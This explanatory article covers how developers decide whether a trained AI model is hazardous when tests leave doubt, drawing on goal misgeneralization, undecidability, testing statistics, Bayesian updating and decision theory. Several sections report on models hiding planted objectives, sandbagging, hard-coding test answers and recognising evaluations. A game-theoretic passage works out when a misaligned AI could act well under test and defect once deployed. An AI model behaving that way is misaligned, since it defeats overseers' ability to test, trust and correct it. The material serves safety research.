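# Deciding whether a learned policy is hazardous when uncertainty remains

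## What is being decided, and why does doubt remain after testing?

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November 2026, reported that many employees no longer believe the two companies can safely release their most powerful models. Its sources were more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some of them expect a technical fix, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether.

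The dispute is an example of the general problem of what to do with an AI model when testing has not settled whether it is dangerous. Before release, a developer normally runs an alignment assessment, a set of tests and analyses to judge whether the model acts as intended. A model can pass the whole assessment while the results still fit several competing hypotheses about what it will do later, some harmless and some dangerous. The doubt that remains is called residual uncertainty. Someone must still decide what to do with the model. That decision draws on statistics to judge how much a clean record proves, on decision theory (the study of choice under uncertainty), and on rules about who has the power to decide.

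### Why training leaves several policies standing

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that turns situations into actions, such as a chess position into a move or a request for software into a program. To make a modern AI model, engineers choose a network with a vast number of adjustable values, a set of examples or practice tasks, and a way of scoring performance. An automatic procedure then adjusts the values until the score is good. The result is a learned policy, which nobody wrote by hand. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described such systems as "grown more than they are built". *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the think tank CSIS, uses his remark to explain why it is hard to identify the reasons for a model's behaviour.

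The score depends only on situations that came up in training. Write T for those situations, and take two policies, π₁ and π₂, that act alike on all of them:

π₁(x) = π₂(x) for every x in T.

Any score computed from T is then the same for both policies, but outside T they can differ without limit. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats this as true by definition for models that classify data, because the training objective measures error on data of the training kind and so does not determine performance on other kinds. Tests add situations to the record and eliminate some policies, but others still agree on the longer record.

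Models can cope with new inputs, which the training score alone would not explain. Training procedures also have inductive biases, which make some of the policies that fit the training data more likely than others. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) write in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two settings of a network's parameters can both do well in training but behave differently afterwards. Which one the developer gets depends on inductive biases and on chance, such as the random values the parameters start from. These biases need not favour the policy the developer intended.

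The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a figure starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a model to play it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the figure still got past the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin.

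The reward in CoinRun was correct throughout, so *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites the case to show that a model can learn a wrong goal even when its designers specified the right one perfectly. Langosco and colleagues pointed out that the goal "go to a tall, left-facing wall" could also explain the runs, and it took further experiments to favour "go right". They also found that the model learned to pursue the coin far more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. This fix is easy only for someone who already suspects that the coin's position is the thing to vary.

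Two policies do not have to score exactly the same in training for the wrong one to be learned. In a small grid game that Shah and colleagues built, a model earned reward for apples, lost it when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields to protect itself. They trained one version on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. The training data contained enough information to distinguish the two goals, since shields never earned any reward. But a policy that overvalued shields scored well enough in short episodes that the model learned it anyway.

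Language models show the same pattern. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten example dialogues in which it asked a user for two unknown quantities and then evaluated an expression. When given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher still asked "What's 6?" before answering. The examples were consistent with asking only for missing values, but also with always asking at least one question first.

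Chance is a separate source of doubt. In CoinRun, the wrong lesson appeared consistently across training runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied the opposite case, in which runs that look identical on ordinary tests produce models that behave differently in use. They compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions and no reason to prefer one. They retrained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, changing arbitrary choices such as the seed. Performance on data like the training data stayed level, but performance on specially designed stress tests varied from run to run.

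Something similar happens with safety behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes an experiment in which five models were fine-tuned (trained a little further) for each combination of starting model and data, using the same settings but different seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed.

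How far this applies to the largest models is less clear. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much models trained with different seeds differ in their predictions for each word fragment. Late in training, the predictions of larger models became similar again faster, while those of smaller models never did. This is somewhat reassuring about differences caused by chance, but not about a wrong lesson that every run learns. The measure is also an average, so it can be small even when two models differ in rare situations. The experiments on games and grids prove that a competent policy with the wrong goal can survive correct training, but they don't measure how often this happens in commercial models.

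### Capability, disposition, hazard, risk

A capability is something a model can do. Shah and colleagues provisionally define a model as capable of a task in some setting if tuning it to do the task well, through instructions or a little further training, is quick compared with learning from scratch. A disposition is what the policy would do if a situation arose, even if it never does, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it.

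The CoinRun model remained capable when the coin moved, but it failed because of its disposition. Whether a failure comes from capability or disposition affects how to fix it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans using an internal model of how the world responds to its actions. Improving the internal model would probably reduce failures from incompetence. But if the policy judges outcomes by a skewed standard, the same improvement could make things worse by helping it plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

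A learned policy is hazardous if it is disposed to cause serious harm in some situation that the system could plausibly meet in use. In its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic named persistent pursuit of dangerous goals, occasional pursuit of them, and innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as possible causes of harm. A policy that makes such mistakes can be hazardous without being misaligned, that is, without having unwanted aims.

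Risk depends on likelihood, severity and the circumstances of use. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) tie any claim of safety to a deployment setting (the users, online services and physical infrastructure that the system interacts with) and a deployment window (the period for which it runs). The developer has to argue that the probability of a catastrophe in that setting and window is below a threshold. They use 0.1% as an illustration and want lower thresholds for worse outcomes. The developer can argue that the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe in any setting, that the safeguards around it would prevent one, or that it could cause one but will not. For much more powerful systems, they add that the developer could rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned trust.

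A model can pose more risk even as its disposition improves. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned to date on almost every dimension it could measure, but judged that the model probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any the company had released. Anthropic compared it to a seasoned mountain guide, who takes more care than a novice but leads clients on harder and more dangerous climbs. Staff trusted the model with more freedom and less supervision, and its rare failures could involve drastic actions.

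### Two errors

Whoever decides can release a hazardous system or withhold a safe one. Better evidence can make both errors less likely, but for a given body of evidence, guarding against one makes the other more likely. For example, a developer that demands more proof before release will hold back more systems that would have done no harm.

The two errors also differ in how easily people detect them. People usually discover a mistaken release through the damage it does, unless the harm is covert, but a mistaken refusal goes unnoticed because a system that nobody uses has no chance to turn out harmless. A mistaken refusal still gives up benefits like those of an unreleased OpenAI model that, according to Mills, helped to solve hundreds of mathematical problems.

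Companies are under commercial pressure to release their models. Employees told Mills they feared executives would put profit before safety. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Because the employees spoke anonymously and the companies were describing their own conduct, these accounts don't establish whether either company is more likely to release a hazardous model or hold back a safe one.

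### The choices

The evidence may support neither "hazardous" nor "acceptably safe". The honest verdict is then "undetermined", but a verdict is not yet a decision, and the decision-maker has more than two options:

- Full release, to the public or to any paying customer, with the developer's ordinary safeguards.
- Restricted deployment, a release with limits on users, tasks, permissions, scale or time. Business Today's *Stop training new models* describes one version under discussion, in which companies would offer advanced models through business, scientific and mathematical applications and keep their full capabilities from the public.
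- Internal deployment only: the company that built the model uses it for real work and nobody else does.
- More testing, which buys information at the price of delay.
- Retraining, in the hope of a better policy.
- Refusal, meaning that nobody uses the model, inside the company or out.

Deploying a model only internally can still be dangerous, though it looks like a cautious middle course, and companies already do it. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide to Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, the company's most capable model as of 15 July was an internal one known only as "Model 2". Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the same report, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), suggests that Model 2 may simply be specialised for internal tasks, but allows that it may be too dangerous to release. Keeping a model in-house therefore doesn't prove that its makers think it hazardous.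 It doesn't prove the model safe either, and Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A model used inside an AI company can affect the code, the security and the training of its successors, so Clymer and colleagues include internal deployment among the decisions a developer has to justify.

Part of the evidence on Mythos Preview came from monitored use by Anthropic's own staff, so the company was partly deploying the model in order to test it. All the severe incidents that Anthropic observed involved earlier versions, before some of its most effective training changes. By then, staff had already used those versions extensively and some outside pilot users had received them. Further training can evidently help, but in every case that *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* covers, fine-tuning made the model substantially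 more harmful than the one it started from. Either way, retraining produces a new policy, to which old test results only partly apply.

### An invented example

Suppose a company has trained a capable general-purpose model, and its record so far is compatible with three hypotheses.

Under hypothesis A, the model acts as intended. Under hypothesis B, it has context-dependent misalignment: unwanted aims or conduct appear only in some situations, and its good behaviour elsewhere is genuine. Under hypothesis C, it has pervasive misalignment: unwanted aims guide it across most situations, but it still behaves well under test, possibly through evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. The policy is hazardous under both B and C. Both can remain possible after good test results, because the tests may never include the situations where B's misalignment appears,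 and C predicts good behaviour under test.

The division between B and C follows one in Anthropic's April report, which called the more serious condition "coherent". Anthropic described a spectrum on which a model's position can be roughly measured by the share of possible inputs that trigger misaligned processing. Mowshowitz doubts that the line, as Anthropic redrew it in August, falls in a useful place. The "context" might be the model's confidence that it isn't being tested, or that it has much to gain, and a model that misbehaves only then could be as dangerous as one whose bad aims are always active. In the example, the line stays sharp and C has much worse payoffs. No one has shown that C describes any real model, and CSIS considers it unproven that models can develop stable objectives that make undermining human control a lasting goal.

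The decision-maker starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis, which is their degree of belief in it before seeing the next piece of evidence. Each outcome has a payoff, which is its value on a single scale where +1 is the benefit of fully releasing a model that acts as intended.

| | A: acts as intended | B: context-dependent misalignment | C: pervasive misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
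| Full release | +1 | −5 | −1000 |
| Restricted deployment | +0.4 | −0.5 | −20 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are made up, and the 0.01 is not an estimate of how often training produces pervasive misalignment. Using the same numbers throughout makes it easier to compare the methods applied to them.

Refusal scores 0 in every column because nothing is gained or lost relative to a world without the model. The benefit it forgoes under A is the +1 in the row for full release. Restricted deployment gives up part of that benefit and still does damage under B and C, because limits on use reduce harm without eliminating it. More testing and retraining have no rows because testing changes the probabilities and retraining replaces the policy they apply to. Internal deployment would need a row, with values that depend on what the company lets the model access, but the example omits it for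 simplicity. The example also omits the hypothesis that the model is well-meaning but error-prone, which in practice belongs on any list of hypotheses.

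## How far can proof and testing settle the question?

In the invented example, the decision would be easy if somebody could establish which of the three hypotheses is true. They might try to prove from the model's code that it never does serious harm, or test it until no reasonable doubt remained. Researchers have worked out precise limits on both methods, though some of these limits matter less in practice than they first appear to.

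### Proof

A computer program may finish and stop, or it may run for ever. Telling which will happen is called the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can solve it for every program and every input. Computer scientists call such a yes-or-no question undecidable, meaning that no single procedure always finishes and gives the right answer. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, explain the idea with a librarian whose catalogue lists whether each book will have a sequel. One author announces that he will look up his own book and do the opposite of what he finds, so either entry would be wrong. A programmer can defeat any supposed halting checker in the same way, by writing a program that does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

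Rice's theorem extends the result to any property of a program's behaviour, as opposed to its text, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has that property. "Never produces a harmful output" is such a property, since a program that stops at once has it and a program written to do damage does not.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, give a short proof for the case of harm. Suppose someone had a checker that could always say correctly whether a given program, run on a given input, will harm people. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program that does two things in order:

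1. It runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world.
2. It carries out some act that harms people.

The new program reaches the second step only if T halts on I, so it harms people exactly when T halts on I. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether T halts on I. No procedure can do that for every T and I, so the checker cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more capable than the best human minds. They define containing it as blocking its actions when there is reason to predict harm and allowing them otherwise, and containment in this sense requires the impossible checker. They assume the machine can simulate any other program and that its input is as complex as the state of the world. They acknowledge that engineers can prove properties of restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains, but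 they think this approach would not work for a superintelligence, because a machine that could help with epidemics or climate change could not be so restricted.

However, Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, and Melo and colleagues call "arbitrary" the keyword. A developer has one model to judge, and the theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe with an argument that works for that program. It also allows a checker that sometimes answers "don't know".

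An example that Alfonseca and colleagues use shows the difference. A busy beaver is a tiny program that writes as many symbols as possible on a blank tape before stopping, and deciding whether an arbitrary program is one is undecidable. When they wrote, the best program known with five working states ran for 47,176,870 steps. Nobody knew whether it was the best possible, because about 40 others had yet to be successfully analyzed. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that it was. This answered the question for one finite class of programs, though it remains undecidable in general. But the proof came 35 years after the program was discovered, and these programs are vastly simpler than a neural network.

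Melo and colleagues point out that a single pass through an ordinary neural network always halts because it takes a fixed amount of computation. If the input is L bits long, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs. In principle, one could run the network on all of them and pass each output to a "judge", a program that returns true for acceptable outputs and false for the rest. This makes the question decidable, but checking every input is impossible in practice. Three hundred bits hold fewer than 40 letters of ordinary text, yet they allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ different inputs, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

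Undecidability can return when a model works as an agent, in a loop where each output leads to the next input, because the loop may never end. Limiting the number of steps removes the problem. In an earlier version of the work, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo and colleagues stress that guaranteeing a system will halt doesn't make it aligned. The guarantee only makes it possible in principle to determine whether the system is aligned.

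They also propose running the judge on every output during use and replacing any output the judge rejects with a harmless dummy. This guarantees that every output satisfies the judge, but someone has to write a judge that recognises harm, which they regard as the main difficulty in practice. The same code may be harmless in one company's network and disastrous in another's. For a model like the one in the example, the practical obstacles to proof are therefore the number of possible inputs and the lack of a precise definition of harm. Rice's theorem would not rule out a proof if a developer could overcome both.

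### Inferring aims from conduct

Without a proof, a developer might try to infer the model's goals and predict its behavior from them. Training and tests reveal only part of the policy, but in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) identify a problem that would remain even if the developer knew the whole policy.

They describe an agent with two components. A reward function R scores each action in each situation, and a planner p turns a reward function into a policy. The observer knows only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and wants to recover R. But every reward function is compatible with every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces π regardless. Three of the compatible explanations show how bad this is:

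- The agent wants exactly what it does. R gives 1 to whatever action π takes and 0 to any other, and the planner picks the action with the highest score.
- The agent wants the opposite of everything it does. R has the reverse sign, and the planner always picks the action with the lowest score.
- The agent wants nothing. R is zero everywhere, and the planner simply produces π.

When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the explanation. All three of these explanations are close to the minimum, since each needs little more than a description of π. Any sensible explanation (p, R) also has a counterpart (−p, −R) that reverses the aims, reverses the planning to match, and is about equally simple. Preferring the simplest explanation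 therefore cannot distinguish an agent's aims from their opposite.

These results depend on measuring length in a "reasonable" programming language, one that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find sensible is more complex than the absurd ones. Their evidence includes the fact that no one has yet found a simple rule for extracting human preferences from human behaviour.

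Their paper is about machines that try to learn what people want, but the mathematics applies equally to people who try to learn what a machine is aiming at. Whether a policy is hazardous depends on its conduct, so someone who knew what it does in every situation would not need to know its aims. Developers have seen the policy in only some situations, and they use a guess about its aims to predict what it will do in the rest. The ambiguity about aims matters because different guesses can lead to different predictions. In CoinRun, a developer who guessed that the policy's aim was "go to the coin" would have made different predictions about untried levels than one who guessed "go right".

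To narrow the choice, the observer must add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational planning. If the observer assumes that the agent plans perfectly, watching it in enough different environments determines R, apart from changes of scale that don't affect its choices. A weaker and more common assumption is noisy rationality, in which the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so better actions are more likely but mistakes still happen.

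Either assumption can lead to errors. If an agent repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake, an observer who assumes noisy rationality will take the mistake for a preference. For example, a model that keeps introducing the same security flaw into code might appear to be doing so on purpose. People often agree about one another's aims, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer that they must share such assumptions. Those assumptions may not hold for a language model, which can excel at one task and fail at a similar one.

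Checking a model's claims against established facts leaves a similar gap. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) describes a hypothetical risky treatment that is known to help 40% of patients. An AI receives one extra fact about each patient, which splits the population into groups of 40% and 60%, and reports how that fact relates to the need for treatment. Suppose that in fact everyone in the smaller group needs the treatment and nobody in the larger group does. A misaligned AI could report instead that two-thirds of the larger group need it and nobody in the smaller group does. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches what the doctors already know. If they follow it, they will treat everyone in the larger group, none of whom the treatment helps.

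If each correct treatment scores +1 and each wrong one −1, the honest report leads to an average score of +0.4 per patient and the false one to −0.6. The example shows that consistency with known data is weak evidence about claims that go beyond the data. It doesn't show that such deception is likely, because Fudenberg and Liang assume the worst case, in which the AI knows the truth and wants to do harm.

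### What a clean record proves

Suppose now that the developer gives up on explaining the policy and simply counts failures. Let q be the probability that the model fails on a single trial, and suppose that the trials are independent and drawn from the conditions of use. The probability of n trials without a failure is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

To find an upper bound on q with 95% confidence, look for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

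(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When q is small, ln(1 − q) is very nearly −q, which gives

q ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in that many trials would be less than one in twenty. This doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability that the model is safe. Even a failure rate of 0.1% may be too high to accept, since it would produce about a thousand failures in a million tasks.

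The bound is also easy to apply to the wrong quantity. Clymer and colleagues' illustrative acceptable risk of 0.1% was the probability of a catastrophe over a whole deployment. If the deployment handles a million requests, the probability per request has to be about one in a billion to keep the total at 0.1%. Demonstrating that by testing would take about 3 billion trials without a failure.

Engineers met this problem long before modern AI. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that their interest began with a requirement that some safety-critical systems have a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the rule above, showing this would take about 3 billion hours of failure-free testing, or some 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need more than three centuries.

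In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded that statistical methods could not establish the reliability that life-critical software needs, because the standard methods required an impractical amount of testing. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the way failures become rarer as engineers fix faults, did not solve this problem. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that the requirements for critical software often lay near or beyond the limits of the state of the art, and that usually nobody had rigorously demonstrated that software in the most critical roles met them.

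Despite both results, testing can support more modest claims. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the levels of reliability that one can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, but also recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

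The conditions behind the 3/n rule often fail for a learned policy. For example, the trials may not be independent. If 3,000 prompts are variations on 30 situations, and the model behaves similarly within each, they provide about as much evidence as 30 trials, and the bound is nearer 10% than 0.1%.

Random testing can miss rare triggers even when the rule holds. Suppose one request in ten million sets off the harmful behaviour. A test of 3,000 random requests has about a 0.03% chance of including one, so the model will almost certainly pass. The bound of 0.1% is correct, but a service that handles ten million requests a day should still expect about one harmful response daily. Whether that is tolerable depends on how bad the response is, which the failure count does not measure.

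The bound also applies only to the conditions the trials sampled. If the developer later gives the model new tools, or a new group of customers uses it for different work, q may change and the old record no longer bounds it. The same problem arises, even with the same users and tools, if the model recognises tests. The trials then sample only how it behaves when it recognises a test, and running more of them only measures that behaviour more precisely.

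### What a pass is worth

Counting failures treats all clean records of the same length alike, but the hypotheses in the example predict clean records with different probabilities. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, takes this into account. For any hypothesis H,

P(H given a pass) = P(pass given H) × P(H) / P(pass).

Suppose the company runs an alignment assessment on its model. A model of type A would pass with probability 0.95, type B with probability 0.40 and type C with probability 0.90. Type B often fails because the assessment includes some of its triggers, while type C usually passes because it recognises the test. Type A's occasional failures are false alarms.

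| | A: acts as intended | B: context-dependent misalignment | C: pervasive misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Probability of a pass | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Prior × probability of a pass | 0.855 | 0.036 | 0.009 |
| Probability after a pass | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Probability after a fail | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.01 |

The products in the third row add up to 0.900, the overall probability of a pass. Dividing each product by 0.900 gives the probabilities after a pass. B falls from 9% to 4%, so the assessment was useful. C stays at exactly 1%, because a model of type C is as likely to pass as a model whose type the company doesn't know. A fail would not change C either. It would make B the most likely hypothesis, but A would still have a 45% chance.

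How much a test result changes the probability of a hypothesis depends on the test's sensitivity to it, meaning the probability that the test detects the hazard if the hazard is there. The assessment has a sensitivity of 60% to hypothesis B and only 10% to hypothesis C. For a single pass to halve the probability of C, the sensitivity to C would need to be about 55%.

Repeating an insensitive test helps little. Ten independent passes would reduce the probability of B to about 2 in 100,000, but that of C only to 0.64%. Independence is also doubtful under C, because a model that passed the first assessment by recognising it as a test would probably recognise the next one too. If it were then certain to pass the second assessment, C's probability would rise slightly after two passes, to about 1.1%, because a model could still have failed under the other hypotheses.

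The result here depends heavily on the invented pass probabilities, which a real developer would need to measure. That is hard to do for C, since nobody has a collection of confirmed cases to try the tests on. Researchers have instead planted unwanted behaviour in models and asked investigators to find it.

### How often audits find a planted behaviour

In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams of people to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams succeeded. This is encouraging, but with only four teams the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%, and all four investigated the same model. *AuditBench* also cites a less favourable 2025 experiment on sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. Investigators who could only converse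 with the models failed to identify which ones were sandbagging.

Human audits are slow, and a team can't repeat one after learning the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues automated the investigation. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model from Meta. The behaviours included flattering users, inventing citations on AI safety and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which produced 56 models.

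The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller AI models. It questioned each target at length and then submitted ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which used another AI model to generate widely varied prompts for the target, raised this to 58.0%.

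The average combines very different success rates. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models but only 22.2% on the hardest. The researchers had trained each group differently, and tools that helped with the easiest group often made results worse on the hardest. Nobody knows which group a future commercial model would resemble, so Sheshadri and colleagues warn that tests on a single kind of target can create false confidence.

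In the invented example, these differences would considerably change how much a pass lowers the probability of B. If the assessment detected B 58% of the time, a pass would lower that probability from 9% to 4.2%. At 35.5% sensitivity, it would fall to 6.3%, and at 22.2%, only to 7.5%.

Different methods also found different behaviours. One tool gave the investigator summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program that puts a model through many scenarios. With these summaries, the investigator's success at recognising models that defer to mistaken users rose from 17 of 64 runs to 41, but its success at recognising models that withhold information to protect animals fell from 60 of 64 runs to 37. A pass therefore means little without a record of which methods the auditors used and which behaviours those methods detect well.

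Tools that inspect a model's internal workings don't rely on what the model says in conversation. They helped somewhat on the easiest models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but were slightly harmful on the hardest. In one case the internal evidence pointed towards programming contests, a good clue that the model faked solutions by hard-coding the answers to tests, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed it. Another tool, meant to make the target more honest, led models to report faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued these false leads.

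These success rates can't be used directly in Bayes' rule as the sensitivity of a company's assessment. The investigator knew there was something to find, which real auditors don't. All the targets had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the same methods would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviour planted by a little extra training may be easier to find than behaviour that arises more diffusely. However, a more capable investigator with better tools might do better. The evidence is weaker still for hypothesis C, because a habit of flattery or a bias about regulation is very different from aims that guide a model across most situations.

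### When a model recognises a test

C's high chance of passing depends on evaluation awareness, and experimental evidence suggests that such awareness affects behaviour. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to reason about a written set of rules against covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better recognition of tests, and the figures do not show how much.

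*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) uses a game to study whether testing can work at all against a model that behaves well in order to be released. A developer faces an AI that is either aligned or misaligned and may run some tests before deciding whether to deploy it. In each test, and again after deployment, the AI chooses a good or bad action. The misaligned type gains R if it takes the bad action in deployment, loses 1 if it takes the good action there, and gets 0 if the developer never deploys it.

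If the AI can tell tests from deployment, the aligned and misaligned types both take the good action in every test, and the misaligned type takes the bad action once deployed. Since both types are certain to pass, Bayes' rule implies that passing doesn't change the developer's probability that the AI is misaligned.

Now suppose that the AI can't tell a test from deployment and has no memory of earlier rounds. The misaligned type must then choose the good action with the same probability everywhere. If it always chooses the good action, it passes but never gets what it wants. If it never does, it fails the first test. When the developer runs N tests and deploys only after N good actions, its best choice is to take the good action with probability

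N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

This is always less than R/(R + 1). Raising it to the power N gives the chance that a misaligned AI passes every test, which falls towards zero as N grows. The number of tests needed depends heavily on how much the AI has to gain, as the formula shows for two values of R:

| Number of tests | Chance of passing them all, R = 1 | Chance of passing them all, R = 99 |
|---|---|---|
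| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 35% |
| 100 | below 10⁻³⁰ | 14% |
| 1,000 | effectively zero | 0.002% |

Tests can also benefit the developer without catching a misaligned AI, because an AI that can't be sure it has left the tests will sometimes take the good action in deployment too. Chen and colleagues show that when both sides have enough to gain from deployment, the developer can do better by using the tests to restrain a misaligned AI than by screening it out. To do this, the developer must commit in advance to a rule for when to deploy and then follow it.

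Completely hiding the difference between testing and deployment is a strong requirement. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that testing AI agents in simulated environments already rests on the assumption that they can't tell the simulation from the real world. Chen and colleagues prove that screening can still work when the AI sees partial clues, given enough tests, as long as every clue it might see in deployment also appears in tests with some minimum probability. The AI may then suspect that it is in deployment, but it can never be certain.

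If some clue appears only in deployment, a misaligned AI can behave perfectly until it sees that clue. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) finds that such an AI may have a good chance of reaching deployment and misbehaving there, and that additional tests do not increase the chance of catching it. The value of further tests may therefore depend less on their number than on whether deployment contains anything the tests lack.

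Chen and colleagues also consider an AI that remembers earlier rounds but doesn't know how many tests there will be. Running a random number of tests can work just as well, but only if the developer commits in advance to deploy at the chosen moment, even though a misaligned AI might then take the bad action. Without that commitment the tests are useless, because the AI knows that the last possible round is deployment, and a developer who anticipates this gains nothing from the earlier good behaviour.

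The game is far simpler than testing a real model, with only two actions and a misaligned AI that calculates its best strategy without error. Real models may make mistakes that reveal their misalignment, and the tests may be easier to recognise than the theory allows. In the invented example, the game shows that C's 0.90 chance of passing depends on the tests as well as the model. If the company could make its tests indistinguishable from real work, further testing could substantially reduce the probability of C. The surest way to do this is to observe the model doing real work, but this exposes people to some of the harm the tests are supposed to prevent.

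## How should likelihood and consequences be combined?

After the pass, the company in the invented example gives hypothesis A a probability of 0.95, B 0.04 and C 0.01. To choose an option, it can calculate the expected value of each one by multiplying the payoff under each hypothesis by that hypothesis's probability and adding the products.

| | From A | From B | From C | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
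| Full release | +0.95 | −0.20 | −10.00 | −9.25 |
| Restricted deployment | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.20 | +0.16 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Restricted deployment ranks best. Full release has a 95% chance of going well, but its 1% chance of losing 1,000 outweighs all the other outcomes in its row.

The payoff of −9.25 is an average over many decisions with the same odds, and no single release would produce it. The usual justification for applying such an average to a one-off decision like the company's is a theorem from the 1940s by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) sets out the theorem's conditions: a person can compare any two gambles, has no circular preferences, would always accept some mixture of a better and a worse outcome in exchange for a middling one, and doesn't change their preference between two gambles when both are mixed with the same third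 gamble. Anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some scale of payoffs, which economists call utility, even in one-off decisions. The scale already includes any dislike of risk, so the payoffs in the example are best read as utilities.

### The release threshold

Suppose for a moment that the company can only release the model or refuse. Let p be the probability that the model is hazardous, b the benefit of releasing a safe model and L the loss from releasing a hazardous one. Release has a positive expected value if

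(1 − p) × b − p × L > 0, which means p < b/(b + L).

If b = 1 and L = 1,000, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If L were only 5, as it is for hypothesis B, the company could accept a probability of up to 17%. Applied in reverse, the formula shows that the 0.1% threshold Clymer and colleagues used as an illustration would suit a developer who considers a catastrophe about a thousand times as bad as a successful release is good.

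A third option changes the threshold. Keep the probability of B at 0.04 and let c be the probability of C, so that A has the remaining 0.96 − c. The expected values are then

- full release: 0.76 − 1,001c
- restricted deployment: 0.364 − 20.4c
- refusal: 0.

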